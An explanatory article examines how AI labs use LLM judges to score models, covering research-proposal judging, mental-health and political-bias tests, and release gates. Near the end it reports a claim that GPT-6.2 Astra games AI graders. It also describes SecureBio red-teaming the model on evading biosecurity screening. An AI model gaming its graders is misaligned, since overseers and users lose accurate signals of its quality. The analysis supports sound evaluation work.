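At first, two researchers who compared the same two proposals agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Judgments that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion matched those of researchers outside that pair of researchers 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often one proposal could appear. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the chosen label 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs.

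The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, which is narrowly above chance for 92 pairs. It reached that score only at its highest reasoning setting, and scored 48% at its lowest. The other models scored between about 41% and the high fifties, which is within the range of chance.

By the formula above, a judge like this saves almost no expert labels. Suppose a lab wants to know how often experts would prefer a new model's proposals to an old model's, and the true answer is close to half. If the judge is right 60% of the time whichever proposal is better, combining its verdicts with 100 expert labels gives an estimate about as precise as 104 expert labels would give alone. With a judge that was right 77% of the time, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 141 expert labels.

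Some of the failures had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite the rubric's instruction not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. Giving the models examples of researchers' past choices helped some of them and not others, and the models' explanations suggest they often learned crude rules, such as which techniques a certain researcher liked.

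The human standard is also open to question. Researchers had 90 minutes to review 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. The researchers' disagreements partly support the objection. In 17% of these disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, which more time wouldn't necessarily resolve.

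Newer models weren't clearly better judges. Baig and colleagues tested models released from late 2025 to mid-2026, and some of the most recent, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, still scored within the range of chance. With so few pairs, the test could miss a small improvement, but the results show no sign of the steady progress that models make on maths and coding. A lab can't assume that its next model will judge this kind of work better just because it is better at most other things.

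### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2025

Three reports from autumn 2025 describe their methods in unusual detail. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers replies to people in distress. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) each describe an automated test of political bias.

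| What the judge scored | Judge | Check on the judge | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies to people in distress | LLM judge, model not named | No figure for agreement with clinicians | Part of standard tests before release; no pass mark given |
| Political bias in ChatGPT | GPT-5 thinking | Comparison with reference responses; no agreement figure | Tracking and improvement |
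| Political even-handedness of six models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% agreement with GPT-5 and 94% with Claude Opus 4.1 | Public comparison |

#### Conversations with people in distress

OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 to respond better to signs of psychosis, self-harm and emotional dependence on ChatGPT. As evidence, it reported an LLM judge's scores on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic, psychiatrists' and psychologists' ratings of about 1,800 responses in total, and its own estimate of how responses changed on live traffic.

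| Topic | Judge's pass rate, August to October | Fall in failures found by the judge | Fall in undesired answers found by clinicians | Estimated fall on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% | about 80% |

The clinicians' ratings showed smaller improvements than the judge's on all three topics. But the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the judge compared it with the August version of GPT-5, so the gap doesn't prove that the judge scored the new model too highly. To check, OpenAI would have to compare the judge's verdicts with clinicians' on the same responses. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses, so no judge could be expected to match an individual clinician much more often than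 that.

There are other reasons to expect the automated test to show a larger gain. OpenAI built it from cases that its earlier models handled badly, and a different model of equal quality would probably do better on those cases. The same written definitions of good and bad behaviour also guided the training and the measurement, so the model could improve on the test without improving on anything the definitions left out.

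It isn't clear which standard the judge applied. OpenAI describes the 92% as the share of responses that comply with its "desired behaviors". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives what seem to be the same results, 0.273 and 0.926, but describes them as the share of responses without disallowed content. These standards differ, because a response can contain no disallowed content and still be a poor answer to someone in a crisis.

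The live estimates depend on finding rare events. OpenAI estimates about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so even an accurate detector could produce mostly false flags, as MagicSchool's judges did. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

#### Two measurements of political bias

OpenAI's test of political bias has about 500 questions. Each of its 100 topics has five questions, written from different political positions. The judge, GPT-5 thinking, scores each response from 0 to 1 for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3.

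Here the judge was one of the models under test and was being compared with its predecessors. OpenAI refined the judge using reference responses, and even those didn't get a perfect score. The reference responses are a real check on whether the judge can identify good answers, but they don't show whether it scores equally slanted answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same way.

OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of live traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. Most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The estimate also counts only bias that the judge detects.

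Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as essays for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Two competitors, Gemini and Grok, scored higher than the judge, so any self-preference wasn't strong enough to put it first.

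Anthropic went further than OpenAI by repeating part of the test with other judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while Anthropic found 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human raters. But the two models may make the same mistakes, and Anthropic doesn't report how often either agreed with people.

The correlation between the two judges' even-handedness scores was 0.86. With only six models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.98.

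Disagreements between judges are more informative than their average scores. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the judges differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude failed such pairs. The judges applied the same rubric differently, though neither was plainly malfunctioning. Publishing only one judge's scores would have hidden the rubric's ambiguity.

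The ranking also depends on how Anthropic set up the models. It tested Claude with its system prompt, which tells it to be even-handed, and GPT-5 without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts like this can make an appreciable difference.

Users may apply a different standard. The political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. That doesn't contradict the companies' scores, because a reply can engage equally with both sides and still strike readers as slanted. A company that wants the public to regard its model as fair also has to ask the public.

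### Scores that affect a release

None of the three reports gives a score that would have stopped a release. OpenAI came closest when it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models, but it didn't publish a pass mark.

The 2026 documents distinguish more clearly between tests that affect decisions and tests run for information. For biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for evaluations that help decide whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability, and for "additional informational assessments".

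Reaching a threshold doesn't necessarily block a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI released it with stronger protections. The threshold changed the conditions of the release, so it worked differently from the release gates that product teams use. Cybersecurity evaluations also may not need an LLM judge, since ordinary code can often check whether an attack on a test system worked. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra remains the clearest public case of poor evaluation results stopping a launch.

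Published scores can also change after a release. On September 22, 19 days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) noted in the system card's change log that it had corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because of a misconfiguration. It had also updated some of its alignment evaluations and added new results for them. Keeping such a log is good practice, but a reader who compares two models from two cards still has to check that both were scored on the same version of the test.

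### What outsiders can check

Anthropic published its questions and the judge's prompts, so anyone can repeat its political test with another judge or other models. But people outside the company can no longer repeat it exactly, because Anthropic retired the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in November 2026. An open-weight judge would have avoided this problem.

When the judge and the questions are private, outsiders can test the model on their own tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

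Such tests are especially useful if models learn to please automated judges. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this has already happened. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, but a lab would struggle to refute it with its own private judge.

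Outside testers have more influence when they get access before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would help someone evade the screening meant to stop biological misuse. SecureBio received access on October 26 and reported its first findings four days later. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused. The findings led OpenAI to fix this before the release on November 17, and the updated variant it supplied refused every request on that test. The public might never have encountered the weakness even without the fix, because variants with the full set of protections had refused throughout.

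Outsiders can't check the figures for live traffic, because the conversations are rightly private and a small sample of public ones would contain almost none of the rare cases. Readers have to trust both the detector that finds those cases and the judge that scores them.

We can deduce a little about a judge's accuracy from published scores. OpenAI's judge passed only 27% of the August model's responses on mental health. If the judge does better than chance, it can't have passed more than 27% of the bad ones, so its specificity on that model was at least 73%. But that minimum doesn't apply to the October model. If the judge passed 99% of that model's good responses and half of its bad ones, a score of 92% would mean that about 14% of the responses were bad, not 8%.

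OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity against clinicians' labels, separately for the old and new models, with the number of labels behind each figure. This would not require releasing any conversations.
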